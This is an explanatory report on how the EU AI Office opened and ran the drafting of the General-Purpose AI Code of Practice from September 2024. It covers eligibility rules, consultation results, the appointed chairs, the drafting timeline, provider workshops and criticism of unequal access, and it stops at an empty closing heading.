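# The September 2024 plenary that opened the drafting of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

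## Why the EU needed a code and how the AI Office prepared the meeting

On 30 September 2024 the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises large AI models, held an online meeting that opened the drafting of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The code would be voluntary and would show developers of these models how to comply with the EU's AI Act. Nearly 1,000 people attended, including model developers, other companies, civil society groups and academics, according to the Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). The AI Office admitted only eligible applicants who had signed up by 25 August.

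The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, had entered into force two months earlier, on 1 August 2024. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which are trained on large amounts of data and can perform a wide range of tasks. The duties in that chapter fall on providers, the companies or bodies that develop such models and place them on the EU market. These duties would apply from August 2025, which gave providers a year to prepare.

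### The duties the Code had to spell out

Article 53 binds every provider. The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official online text, lists four duties:

- The provider must keep technical documentation of the model, covering its training, its testing and the results of its evaluation, and hand it to the AI Office or a national authority on request.
- It must inform downstream providers, the companies that build their own AI systems on the model, well enough that they understand its capabilities and limits and can meet their own obligations.
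- It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes detecting and respecting the notices by which rightsholders reserve their works from data mining.
- It must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training, following a template from the AI Office.

Providers of free and open-source models escape the first two duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

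Systemic risk is the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most capable models, and providers of models with this risk have further duties under Article 55. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training uses more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. According to the European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024), providers of these models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

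An engineer could not tell from either article how much detail makes a summary "sufficiently detailed", which tests count as an evaluation, or what level of cybersecurity is adequate. The Code had to settle these questions, which legislators had left open partly for political reasons. Zenner and Kutterer (2024), in *Pivotal moment for EU AI regulation*, describe the last phase of the negotiations, in which Zenner took part as an adviser to a member of the European Parliament (MEP). France, Germany and Italy feared that early regulation of the models would hold back European start-ups such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha, while the Parliament wanted a comprehensive legal framework. As a compromise, the law would state the duties, and codes and technical standards would supply the details.

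According to Zenner and Kutterer, Commissioner Thierry Breton had pushed for a code of practice and took the idea from the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation. Many auditors of the first version of that code, from 2018, thought that companies had committed to the minimum and acted late. The Commission responded by pressing the companies to do more, bringing in civil society and getting the participants to appoint an independent academic as chair. Zenner and Kutterer regard the revised version as the AI Office's blueprint.

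The Code is voluntary, but providers have a practical reason to follow it. Under Article 53, a provider may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised European standard exists. A provider that follows neither an approved code nor such a standard still has the same duties, and must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

### What Article 56 required and what the AI Office chose

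Article 56 governs how codes are drawn up. Under its third paragraph, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 56*, the AI Office "may invite" all providers of general-purpose AI models, along with national authorities, to participate in drawing up a code. Civil society organisations, industry, academia, downstream providers and independent experts "may support the process". This wording gives no one, including providers, a right to participate. The Act's preamble is no firmer. Under the European Commission's *Recital 116*, the AI Office "could, where appropriate, consult" civil society and other experts.

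The Act is more definite about content and dates. The AI Office and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, had to aim for a code that covered at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and that took account of all interested parties, "including affected persons". The Code had to be ready by 2 May 2025 at the latest. The AI Office and the Board would then assess whether it was adequate and publish the result, and the Commission could approve it and give it general validity across the EU. (The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since rewritten this paragraph. The Commission now makes the assessment, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and the new wording no longer contains the power to grant general validity.)

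If nobody could finish a code by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found the result inadequate, the Commission "may" set common rules through an implementing act, a binding measure that a committee of member states first examines. The AI Office went further than the law in one passage of its call for participants, where it wrote that the Commission "will" provide such rules if the Code proves inadequate. Because the law did not require the Commission to act, a failed drafting process could have left providers with duties in force and neither a code nor common rules to explain them.

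The AI Act therefore left the AI Office free to draft with the providers alone, and some MEPs believed the Office planned to start that way. In July 2024 a group of them, including Brando Benifei, who had helped to draft the Act, wrote to object. ANSA's *AI office must open to society, academia, businesses* (2024) quotes their fear that providers would "define concrete practices on their own terms". They asked for an inclusive process involving companies, academia and civil society. According to Bertuzzi's *EU's AI Office to make open call for help* (2024), Breton replied that participation would be based on an open call, which might go out as early as the following week.

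It is hard to tell whether the letter changed the plan. The call went out within a week, which suggests it was already in preparation, though the plan the MEPs objected to may well have been real when they heard of it. The AI Office went further than the law required by putting civil society, rightsholders and academics in the same plenary as the providers, with the same opportunity to comment on each draft.

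The AI Office also designed much of the rest of the process itself. Article 56 does not mention a plenary, working groups, independent chairs, or the separate workshops between the chairs and the model providers. The AI Office justified the workshops by calling providers the "main addressees" of the Code, and promised to keep them transparent, for instance by sending minutes to the whole plenary. Zenner and Kutterer still expected the workshops to let the companies "dominate the drafting process". This was a milder form of the MEPs' earlier concern about providers shaping the Code in isolation.

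### The call for participants

The AI Office published its call for applications on 30 July 2024, two days before the Act entered into force, and closed it on 25 August. Applicants could join one or more of four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, identifying and assessing systemic risks, mitigating those risks, and risk management inside the companies. All meetings would be online, and neither participants nor chairs would be paid.

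Every organisation had to be listed in the Transparency Register, the EU's public list of groups that try to influence its policy. The other conditions differed by category.

| Applicant | Link to the EU | What else the applicant had to show |
|---|---|---|
| Model providers | Existing or planned operations | That they meet the Act's definition of a provider |
| Downstream providers and other industry organisations | Existing or planned operations | A legitimate interest in the Code |
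| Academics, independent experts and expert organisations | None | Expertise in the subject of at least one working group |
| Civil society, rightsholders' and other stakeholder organisations | Establishment or physical presence | A legitimate interest, and that they represent an affected group |

These conditions restricted civil society most. An American company could qualify by showing that it was taking genuine steps to enter the EU market, such as appointing a legal representative, and an American professor needed no link to Europe. An American campaign group without a European office could not join as a stakeholder organisation, although one with a research record might have been able to apply in the expert category. The AI Office advised individual rightsholders and others who represented only themselves to work through an association.

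The category also determined what a participant could do later. Providers assessed for themselves whether they met the definition and supplied the evidence. On that basis, they were invited to the workshops and could say at the closing plenary whether they expected to use the Code.

People who wanted to chair a working group applied through the same form. The AI Office asked these candidates for expertise, experience running comparable processes, and independence, which it defined as having no financial or other interest that could affect their impartiality. They had to declare any interests related to the Code and be available every week from September 2024 to April 2025.

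### The consultation

In parallel, the AI Office ran a public consultation with no eligibility test. In its background paper for respondents, *Future-Proof AI Act*, it promised that the answers would "form the basis of the first drafting iteration of the Code". It also planned to use them when preparing its template for the training-data summary. The questionnaire, available only in English, had three parts: transparency and copyright for all models, the additional rules for models with systemic risk, and the later review and monitoring of the Code. Respondents could answer as much of it as they liked and attach one document, for which the AI Office offered a template organised by working group.

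The consultation's original deadline was 10 September, six weeks after the launch. On 8 August eleven trade associations asked for at least two more weeks. In CCIA's *Joint Industry Request To Extend Deadline For Trustworthy General-Purpose AI Consultation* (2024), they argued that they had to gather positions from member companies during the summer recess, reminded the Commission of its commitment to take holidays into account, and wrote that "quality should prevail over speed". The AI Office later moved the deadline to 18 September, making the consultation seven weeks long (Homo Digitalis, 2024). The associations' argument would have been stronger for the call for participants, which was shorter and fell entirely within the holidays, but they did not ask for an extension to that call in the letter.

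Model providers, downstream providers, industry bodies, academia, civil society and rightsholders sent almost 430 submissions, according to the European Commission's *Industry, academia and civil society contribute to the work* (2024).

### How strict was the screening?

In the call, the AI Office undertook to verify each applicant's eligibility and then confirm participation. The European Commission's *AI Office received strong interest for participation* (2024), a notice of 6 September, put the number of applications at almost 1,000, from organisations and individuals worldwide. The AI Office was still checking them and promised every applicant a result. It had already told all applicants about the meeting on 30 September, but this did not confirm their place. The plenary was 25 working days after the closing date, so the AI Office would have had to clear about 40 files a day, each containing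 evidence of expertise, legitimate interest or operations in the EU.

The published totals suggest that the AI Office refused few applicants. Almost 1,000 applied and nearly 1,000 took part in the plenary. The European Commission's web page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, as it stood in March 2025, describes those participants as "the eligible respondents to the call". If both totals were between 950 and 999, the AI Office would have turned away at most 49 applicants, or about one in twenty. This bound is rough because an organisation that applied once may have sent several people, and the same page also puts the number of participants in the drafting at more than 1,000. None of these notices gives the number of refusals.

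The AI Office most likely screened the applications only lightly. The conditions in the call may have kept out more groups than the screening did, since a campaign group with no office in Europe had little reason to apply. Those conditions are therefore probably a better guide than the screening to how representative the plenary was.

### The timetable in days

The consultation closed on 18 September, which left the AI Office 12 days to read almost 430 submissions before the plenary on 30 September. The original deadline would have left 20 days, and the full two-week extension that the trade associations requested would have left six. With 12 days, the AI Office could present only initial results at the meeting.

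The second interval, from the plenary to the legal deadline of 2 May 2025, was 214 days. The Act had allowed 274 days from its entry into force, so preparing for the plenary had used 60 of them, a little over a fifth.

The drafting plan fit a lot of work into 214 days. The call provided for a first draft, three rounds of discussion and a final text, with two weeks for written comments in each round. The comment periods took up 42 days, leaving 172 days for four versions of the text, or an average of 43 days each. In that time, which included Christmas, the chairs had to digest the comments, meet the providers and write. The AI Office planned to present the finished Code at a closing plenary in April, between two days and a month before the deadline.

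## What was announced on 30 September 2024 and who was put in charge

At the plenary, the AI Office explained how it would run the drafting, named the people who would lead it and presented the first results of the consultation (Bertuzzi, 2024, *Leaders on EU's AI code of practice named as work kicks off*). These items fit the agenda the European Commission had published beforehand, which covered the working groups, the timeline, the expected outcomes and the consultation. Bertuzzi also reports that the first draft was due in early November. Model providers would have a first workshop of their own in mid-October, according to Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice*.

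The meeting was closed, and no transcript, recording or slides from it appear to be public. Information about it comes from the Commission's notices, a few press reports and a summary by one participant, CEPIC (2024), an association of picture agencies whose executive director, Sylvie Fodor, attended. CEPIC describes the plenary as a session "to discuss the survey results" but recounts no discussion. The meeting was probably closer to a briefing than a negotiation, because participants had no draft text to debate and the AI Office was to present every item on the agenda.

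### The attendance figure

On the morning of the meeting, the European Commission published a notice that the AI Office would start the process "later today" and that nearly 1,000 attendees "will take part". After the meeting, the Commission changed the text to the past tense and kept the number. Euractiv reported that a spokesperson had said by email that the Commission "welcomed almost 1,000 participants". The opening of that report appears in apDC's *Commission discloses disagreements between general-purpose AI providers and other stakeholders* (2024).

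The figure was released in advance, so it can only be the number of people the Commission expected. It probably came from the number of applications, which was also almost 1,000. We don't know how many people connected, and some of those who registered will have stayed away, as happens at any free online event. "Nearly 1,000" is therefore best read as the plenary's approximate membership, not its attendance that day.

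This also weakens the estimate that the AI Office refused at most about one applicant in twenty. If the Commission reused the number of applications as its attendance figure, comparing the two cannot show how many applicants the AI Office refused.

Larger figures appeared later. A week after the meeting, the Advertising Information Group's *AIG Newsletter 7 October 2024* (2024) put attendance at "over a thousand" without giving a source. By March 2025, the European Commission counted more than 1,000 participants in the drafting as a whole. In *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, Marcelin and Apraxine (2025) cite the Commission for "nearly 1 400 participants" in the first round of drafting.

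The figure of 1,400 is poor evidence of how many people attended on 30 September. It need not conflict with the lower figure, because the two measure different things. The plenary may have grown after September, and a broader count could include the observers whom the AI Office invited from public bodies around the world. But neither explanation is documented, and the gap of some 400 people is large. Marcelin and Apraxine are also imprecise about the same period. They say the experts started drafting in July 2024, when the AI Office had only just published the call, whereas the chairs dated the start of their work to October in the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024).

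An organiser could avoid this confusion by publishing three separate numbers: how many applied, how many were admitted and how many connected.

### What the consultation showed

The AI Office presented results from the closed questions, which it could tabulate quickly. CEPIC's summary, the most detailed, reports that 32% of the 427 respondents came from industry, 25% were rightsholders, 16% came from civil society and 13% from academia. It does not list the categories of the remaining 14%. Around 250 of the organisations were based in the EU. At least half of the respondents were start-ups or organisations with fewer than 49 employees.

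Robert Gorwa, a researcher at the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, asked the Commission in January 2025 for all the submissions. His *Consultation on 'Trustworthy General-Purpose AI'* reports 22 from model providers and 11 from public authorities. Providers therefore sent about 5% of the submissions, and rightsholders sent almost five times as many as providers. Few companies develop such models, so the small share does not mean that providers stayed away.

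Respondents as a whole agreed most widely on risk mitigation inside the companies. About 90% supported data governance, and as many supported designing models to be reliable, fair and secure. Respondents also broadly agreed on governance measures such as keeping datasets and decisions traceable, publishing reports on each model and providing for human oversight. Most of these measures are easy to endorse in general terms, because a company can support data governance, for example, without accepting any particular limit on its data.

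On transparency, between 70% and 80% of respondents supported three items about training data: publicly available content scraped from the internet, copyright-protected content licensed from rightsholders, and data from public or open repositories. CEPIC does not state the question, but these were most likely the sources that respondents wanted providers to disclose. Only about half supported the most popular items about the model itself, which included a description of its intended tasks, its licence and the types of input and output it handles.

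CEPIC describes the result on training data as "very large agreement across stakeholders", but there were too few providers for the overall percentage to show that. If all 427 respondents had answered a question and all 22 providers had opposed the measure, support could still have reached 95%. (Respondents could skip questions, so the real totals were probably lower.) To find out what providers wanted, the AI Office had to separate their answers from the rest.

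It did so at the plenary, and the two groups' answers differed. CADE's *EU GPAI Code of Practice drafting sparks disagreements* reports that the other stakeholders favoured disclosing data sources such as licensed and scraped content, while providers were less willing to share information about open datasets. The groups also differed on strict risk measures such as third-party audits, in which an outside body examines a company's models or its handling of risk. CADE gives no percentages for either disagreement, so it is hard to tell how far apart the groups were.

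Providers' reluctance to disclose their use of open datasets may be due to the fact that anyone can download them. Once a provider names an open dataset, rightsholders can search it for their own works, which they cannot do with a private collection. Disclosure would then expose the provider to copyright claims as well as to its competitors. If this is right, the dispute concerned copyright as much as transparency, and the AI Office had good reason to give both subjects to the same working group.

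Outsiders have struggled to check the AI Office's summary against the submissions. The questionnaire included a warning that contributions might be made public, but researchers had to file formal requests to see them. In *All responses to the consultation on Trustworthy General-Purpose AI*, Veale asked for the full set in January 2025 and later narrowed the request to 15 documents. The Commission sent the survey forms but, according to Veale, left out the files respondents had attached, which often contained the whole substance of the response. Veale was still asking for them in September 2025, a year after the consultation closed.

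### The four working groups

The AI Office divided the work among four groups, largely following the structure of the Act. One group dealt with the duties that Article 53 places on all providers, and the other three shared the duties that Article 55 adds for models with systemic risk. The table combines the Commission's list of names with the tasks set out in the call, which King & Spalding's *EU AI Office Issues Call for Participants* summarises.

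| Working group | Main duties it had to spell out | Chair | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency and copyright | Article 53: documentation, information for downstream providers, copyright policy | Nuria Oliver (transparency) and Alexander Peukert (copyright) | Rishi Bommasani (transparency) and Céline Castets-Renard (copyright) |
| 2. Risk identification and assessment | Article 55: evaluating models and assessing systemic risks | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi and Alexander Zacherl |
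| 3. Technical risk mitigation | Article 55: reducing systemic risks; cybersecurity of the model and its hardware | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera and Nitarshan Rajkumar |
| 4. Internal risk management and governance | Article 55: company procedures for managing risk; tracking and reporting serious incidents | Marietje Schaake | Markus Anderljung and Anka Reuel |

Nine of the 13 experts worked on rules for the most capable models, and four on rules for every provider. This was a reasonable division of the technical work, since methods for assessing and reducing systemic risk were still new. But it did not reflect where public interest lay, because rightsholders alone had sent a quarter of the consultation responses, and their main concerns fell to the four experts working on rules for every provider.

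That group had two co-chairs because its subjects call for different expertise. The AI Office explained that one had a deep background in European copyright law and the other extensive knowledge of AI transparency. Peukert, a law professor at Goethe University Frankfurt, had worked on copyright for over 25 years and had recently chaired the European Copyright Society. Oliver holds a doctorate in AI from MIT, directs the research foundation ELLIS Alicante and sits on the board of Spain's AI supervisory agency as an independent member. The AI Office split the vice-chairs in the same way. Bommasani, who studied the societal impact of general-purpose models at Stanford, covered transparency, and Castets-Renard, who taught law at the University of Ottawa, covered copyright.

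Samwald, an associate professor at the Medical University of Vienna, led the group on risk assessment. According to the Commission's profile, Samwald researches how to use AI in science and medicine while keeping the systems safe and reliable. The vice-chairs had more direct experience with the task. Zacherl had helped build the team that evaluates autonomous systems at the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and Ziosi was researching standards for such models at Oxford.

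Bengio, the best-known appointee, was a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder of the research institute Mila. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for work on deep learning, the method behind current AI models. Privitera had founded the KIRA Center, a policy non-profit in Berlin, and was lead writer of an international scientific report on AI safety with 75 expert co-authors. Rajkumar, a doctoral candidate at Cambridge, had co-founded the UK AI Safety Institute while advising a British minister, and had earlier done research at Mila.

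The group on governance included Schaake, who had been a member of the European Parliament from 2009 to 2019 and was now a fellow at Stanford. Anderljung had worked on AI regulation at the research organisation GovAI and in the UK Cabinet Office, and Reuel was writing a doctorate on technical AI governance at Stanford.

### Did the appointments meet the criteria?

According to the Commission, the AI Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and independence, and also aimed for geographical diversity and gender balance. Readers can roughly check each criterion against the published profiles.

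Zenner and Kutterer had argued in August that the AI Office should choose the chairs on merit, by which they meant strong knowledge of general-purpose models and experience running committees at European or international level. The choice mattered greatly to them because the chairs would be the "de facto pen holders" of the Code. The people appointed largely meet their standard on subject knowledge. The profiles show committee experience less consistently, though they are too short to prove that anyone lacked it. The clearest gap is in cybersecurity. Working Group 3 had to set out how providers protect their models and hardware, but none of its three leaders' profiles mentions work on the subject.

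Euractiv called the list "academically skewed", and ten of the 13 people on it did hold a post or were studying for a doctorate at a university or research institute. The AI Office's conditions made this likely. The independence requirement worked against company employees, and only people with another source of income could easily do unpaid work every week for seven months. An organiser who wants more practitioners in these roles would probably have to pay them.

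**Independence.** None of the profiles lists a current job at a model provider, though Zacherl had previously worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and some of the others had worked in industry. The profiles do not cover shareholdings, consultancy or research funding. By March 2025, the chairs' description of their selection in the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) included "absence of financial interests" as part of independence, a phrase missing from the same passage of the first draft. Readers still had to rely on the AI Office's judgement, because the profiles do not include the declarations of interest that candidates had to make.

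Ten of the 13 experts were EU citizens, two were Canadian and one was American, which is consistent with Kroet's (2024) report that they came from the EU, the US and Canada. The group was much less European by workplace, since only Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and Privitera had their main post in the EU. Seven worked or studied at universities in the US, Canada or the UK, three of them at Stanford. The profiles of Zacherl and Anderljung do not name a main workplace.

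The EU citizens came from seven countries: Germany, Italy, Spain, France, Austria, the Netherlands and Sweden. Four of them were German, including Privitera, who is also an Italian citizen. ANSA's *Work begins on EU Code of Conduct on GPAI models* (2024) counts Privitera as one of two Italians. The list covered western Europe and North America fairly widely but no other region. It included nobody from the 13 countries that have joined the EU since 2004, and no citizens of countries in Asia, Africa or Latin America.

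Five of the 13 leaders were women, including two of the five chairs and co-chairs. Two of the governance group's three leaders were women, while the technical mitigation group had no women among its leaders.

### The objections to the selection

On 24 September, six days before the plenary and before the names were known, Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *EU lawmakers question commission's selection of chairs* that three MEPs were questioning how the Commission was making the appointments. Bertuzzi had learned that a change in the Commission's leadership might have disrupted the process. According to Digital Watch, the MEPs were concerned about the timing and the leaders' international expertise. They presumably feared that the leaders would have too little of it, since Digital Watch answers the concern by pointing out that the appointees came from institutions across the globe.

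The list largely met that criticism. Zenner and Kutterer had argued for including foreign experts because many leading specialists in AI safety worked outside the EU, the Act required the Code to take international approaches into account, and companies from outside Europe would more readily accept a code written by respected experts. They also wanted strong EU representation. The AI Office could satisfy both wishes by appointing Europeans who worked at foreign universities, alongside Bengio and two other non-Europeans. The drawback was that fewer of the drafters worked in the European institutions and companies that the Code would affect.

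Zenner and Kutterer had also suggested an additional chair to coordinate the working groups, but the AI Office's list of 30 September did not include one. A coordinator would have been useful where subjects overlapped. Third-party audits, for instance, could belong to risk assessment or to company governance. The chairs had to settle such questions among themselves or with the AI Office, and in the first draft they placed independent expert assessments under governance.

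The complaint about timing was better founded. Zenner and Kutterer had expected the appointments in mid-September, but the Commission published the names only on the day of the plenary, so participants could not raise a possible conflict of interest before the chairs took up their roles. The chairs then had about five weeks to work through 427 submissions, meet the providers and write the first draft. In that draft they wrote that there had been "insufficient time to produce detailed proposals". Appointing them two weeks earlier would have given them roughly 40% more time, although most of the consultation responses might not have been available at the start.

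Questions about the appointment of the chairs and vice-chairs continued after the experts had published their first draft and collected written comments on it. Parltrack's *Written questions of Svenja Hahn* includes a question on the appointments that the MEP submitted to the Commission on 5 December 2024.

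## How the working groups ran and who had access to the drafters

The first meeting after the plenary was for model providers only. After that, the chairs repeatedly presented a draft, discussed it online with participants, collected written comments and revised the text. They asked for comments on three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025.

### The first round, step by step

1. On 23 October 2024, the chairs and vice-chairs held a workshop with the providers. The first draft was still three weeks away, so the plan was to ask guiding questions, some of them based on the providers' answers to the consultation. The workshop followed the Chatham House rule, under which people may repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. The AI Office planned to give the plenary only high-level minutes, according to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers*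 (2024).
2. On 14 November, about a week later than planned, the Commission published the first draft. The chairs had based it on the consultation and the provider workshop, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024).
3. From 18 to 21 November, the four working groups met. Participants could comment orally, put questions to the chairs and answer the chairs' own questions in polls.
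4. On 22 November, the plenary heard a summary of these meetings.
5. At noon on 28 November, written comments closed. The chairs received 354 submissions, as the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) records.
6. Between 27 November and 11 December, the chairs presented their work to the AI Board's steering group on general-purpose AI, then to the full Board, and finally to a working group of the European Parliament.
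7. On 19 December, the Commission published the second draft.

The first draft came out on a Thursday and the working groups began meeting the following Monday, so some participants had only one full working day to read it. The chairs had only 21 days between the deadline for comments and the second draft, an average of about 17 submissions a day.

Providers spoke to the chairs 26 days before the working groups met, when no draft existed yet. That meeting may have mattered more than the later workshops, because people who comment on a draft mostly respond to what is already in it.

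### What changed in the later rounds

In the second round, participants had 27 days to comment instead of 14, although the period included Christmas. Working Group 1 now held separate meetings on transparency and copyright. Written comments closed on 15 January 2025, but the governance group met on the 16th and the copyright group on the 17th, so participants in those groups had to send their comments before they could hear the chairs discuss the draft. The provider workshops followed a week later, and providers could still raise in person anything they had left out of their written comments.

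The third draft was due in the week of 17 February but appeared on 11 March. Participants had 19 days to respond. The chairs added an executive summary and an interactive website, and planned extra workshops for civil society and downstream industry, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). Over the three rounds, participants had 60 days for written comments, instead of the 42 originally planned.

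### Which channels each group had

The table shows the channels in the Commission's notices up to March 2025.

| Group | Live contact with the chairs | Written comments |
|---|---|---|
| Model providers | Four rounds of provider workshops, plus the working groups and plenaries | Yes |
| Other participants | Working groups and plenaries; extra workshops planned for civil society and downstream industry in the third round | Yes |
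| Member states | Meetings of the AI Board and its steering group on general-purpose AI | Yes |
| Observers, such as public agencies from outside the EU | Plenary, as observers | Yes |

Member states had fewer meetings than the providers but more formal power, since the AI Board would help assess the finished Code. This gave companies a reason to lobby national governments as well as the chairs.

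There was a good case for the provider workshops, since providers would have to carry out the measures and knew best which ones were feasible. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain described the arrangement as a possible compromise, in which the AI Office included civil society, though it did not have to, and gave providers direct access. But providers also benefit from lighter duties, and other participants did not hear the providers' claims, so they could not challenge them.

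### The investigation of April 2025

Farrell's comment comes from *Coded for Privileged Access*, the most detailed account of the drafting from the participants' side. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, published it with LobbyControl, another campaign group, on 30 April 2025. They interviewed insiders and analysed lobby papers, including confidential ones that Google and Microsoft had sent to member states.

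The investigators do not say how many people they interviewed, and several sources are anonymous. The participants they name come from civil society, think tanks and a writers' organisation, the European Writers' Council, which confirmed in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) that it had spoken to them. The investigation is therefore good evidence of how the process looked from outside the provider workshops, but much weaker evidence of what happened inside them.

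Participants submitted questions before the meetings through Slido, an online polling tool, and voted for the ones they wanted answered. The AI Office normally took the top ten, though some sources said it sometimes avoided controversial questions. Participants could not unmute themselves, and there was no chat. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human rights organisation, said they could only react to speakers with emojis.

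The Commission's mention of "verbal feedback" makes the meetings sound more open. Both accounts can be true, because participants could apply for speaking slots. COMMUNIA (2025), an association that defends users' rights in copyright law, reports positions that other stakeholders stated at a meeting on the third draft. But according to the investigation, participants sometimes had to request a slot before they had received the document under discussion. None of these accounts describes the kick-off plenary, which may have run differently.

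The AI Office needed a way to select questions from hundreds of online participants. Voting on Slido favoured large groups and those that could organise support, which small organisations struggled to do without knowing who else was there. Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, asked for a full list of participants but did not receive one, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards. The providers would also have lost most votes because there were so few of them, which is another argument for giving them a separate meeting.

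The investigators cite a reported list of organisations invited to the provider workshops. Fifteen of them, nearly half, were US companies, which implies just over 30 invitations. The list included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, along with European developers such as Mistral AI. The list does not show who attended.

Sources told the investigators that the AI Office had not circulated minutes of these workshops, despite promising them in October and again in December. If they are right, this is the most serious finding about the meetings, because the AI Office had relied on the minutes to make the separate workshops acceptable. It could have kept the promise without much difficulty, since for a later code on labelling AI-generated content, the European Commission published minutes and a participant list with its report on the first meetings, *First working groups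 convened to advance Code of Practice* (2025).

Civil society organisations had long asked for their own workshop but got one only after the third draft. Van der Geest said the organisers told them only minor changes were still possible. Some organisations, including Reporters Without Borders, left the process. Others stayed because they feared the Code would be weaker without them.

The Commission rejected the criticism. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that nobody received "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). This is true of the working groups and written comments, but it is hard to reconcile with the Commission's web page, which says that providers are invited to dedicated workshops "in addition to their Plenary participation".

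### Access after the third draft

Access probably became more unequal after March 2025. In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, an analysis for the European Policy Centre, Torchio and Goodger (2025) report that experts in the working groups complained of a distinct lack of transparency in the final months. The experts said this had not been a problem at the start.

*How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) makes the stronger allegation that a few leading US companies had bilateral meetings with the Commission and exclusive access to the latest text. Nemitz was a director at the Commission until he retired that year, so he may have been well informed, but the article is an opinion piece and gives no source for the claim. If the claim is correct, these companies had a larger advantage than the workshops gave them, since the other participants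 had seen no new text since 11 March. Providers also had at least one more workshop, which a timeline by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) places between 30 June and 3 July, shortly before the final text came out on 10 July.

### The consultants and the complaint to the Ombudsman

The AI Office hired the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Brussels think tank CEPS to support the drafting. They would be "managing the drafting process", according to MLex's *EU AI Office delegates codes of practice for AI models*. Insiders described a more limited role to Corporate Europe Observatory, saying the consultants dealt with stakeholders, handled communications, collected questions for the meetings, and reviewed or summarised written comments.

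Summarising comments can still give consultants influence. The chairs were unpaid and had hundreds of submissions to read, so they may often have relied on the summaries. No one has shown that the consultants slanted any of them.

The investigation found that all three had ties to model providers:

- Microsoft chose Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its AI assistant Copilot, and named it a partner of the year in late 2024, when Wavestone was already working for the AI Office.
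- Accenture, which bought Intellera in April 2024, describes itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, among others.
- CEPS had Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members, who pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year.

Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. He thought they could be politically problematic, though "not illegal", and wanted to know whether the consortium had declared them to the Commission. Wavestone declined to say what it did for the AI Office, and the other two did not respond.

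Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. They were due to file the complaint on 4 June 2025, according to *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025). They argued that the Commission should reject any consultancy with a vested commercial interest. EU financial rules partly support this argument. A conflicting interest can disqualify a contractor merely by putting impartial work at risk, so the complainants would not have to prove that the consultants had changed the Code.

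The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, does not appear to have published a decision on the complaint about the consultants' possible conflict of interest. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* lists three ongoing inquiries into AI, none about the consultants. One concerns the Code, but it is about the reporting of energy consumption. Anjinho closed an inquiry on that subject in October 2026, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026).

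### Industry's complaints about the procedure

Companies also thought the process was unfair to them. In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Developers were outnumbered. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations, of which the 30 or so on the workshop list made up about 8%. But those 30 met the chairs in workshops without the other participants, who had to share the chairs' attention with hundreds of others. A provider that attended everything therefore had more live contact with the drafters than any other kind of participant.

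Some in industry also doubted that the drafters were neutral. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, loosely describes the working groups as "led by members of civil society", though the drafters were mostly academics.

Groups representing writers and technology companies objected to the timing for opposite reasons. The European Writers' Council complained to Commissioner Henna Virkkunen about a "rushed procedure". CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025) criticised "major delays and missed deadlines", although CCIA, a technology industry association, had asked for a longer consultation in 2024. The complaints are compatible because participants often had little time to respond to a document, yet the process as a whole overran. Providers received the final text only 23 days before their duties began.

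Torchio and Goodger are more favourable, concluding that the Commission "for the most part, skilfully managed" an inclusive process. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some observers praised the process as inclusive but saw its speed and the technical knowledge it required as barriers. Giving every participant the same meetings would not have removed those barriers, because many civil society groups had only one or two people to follow the whole process, while large companies had entire policy teams.

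### Did unequal access change the text?

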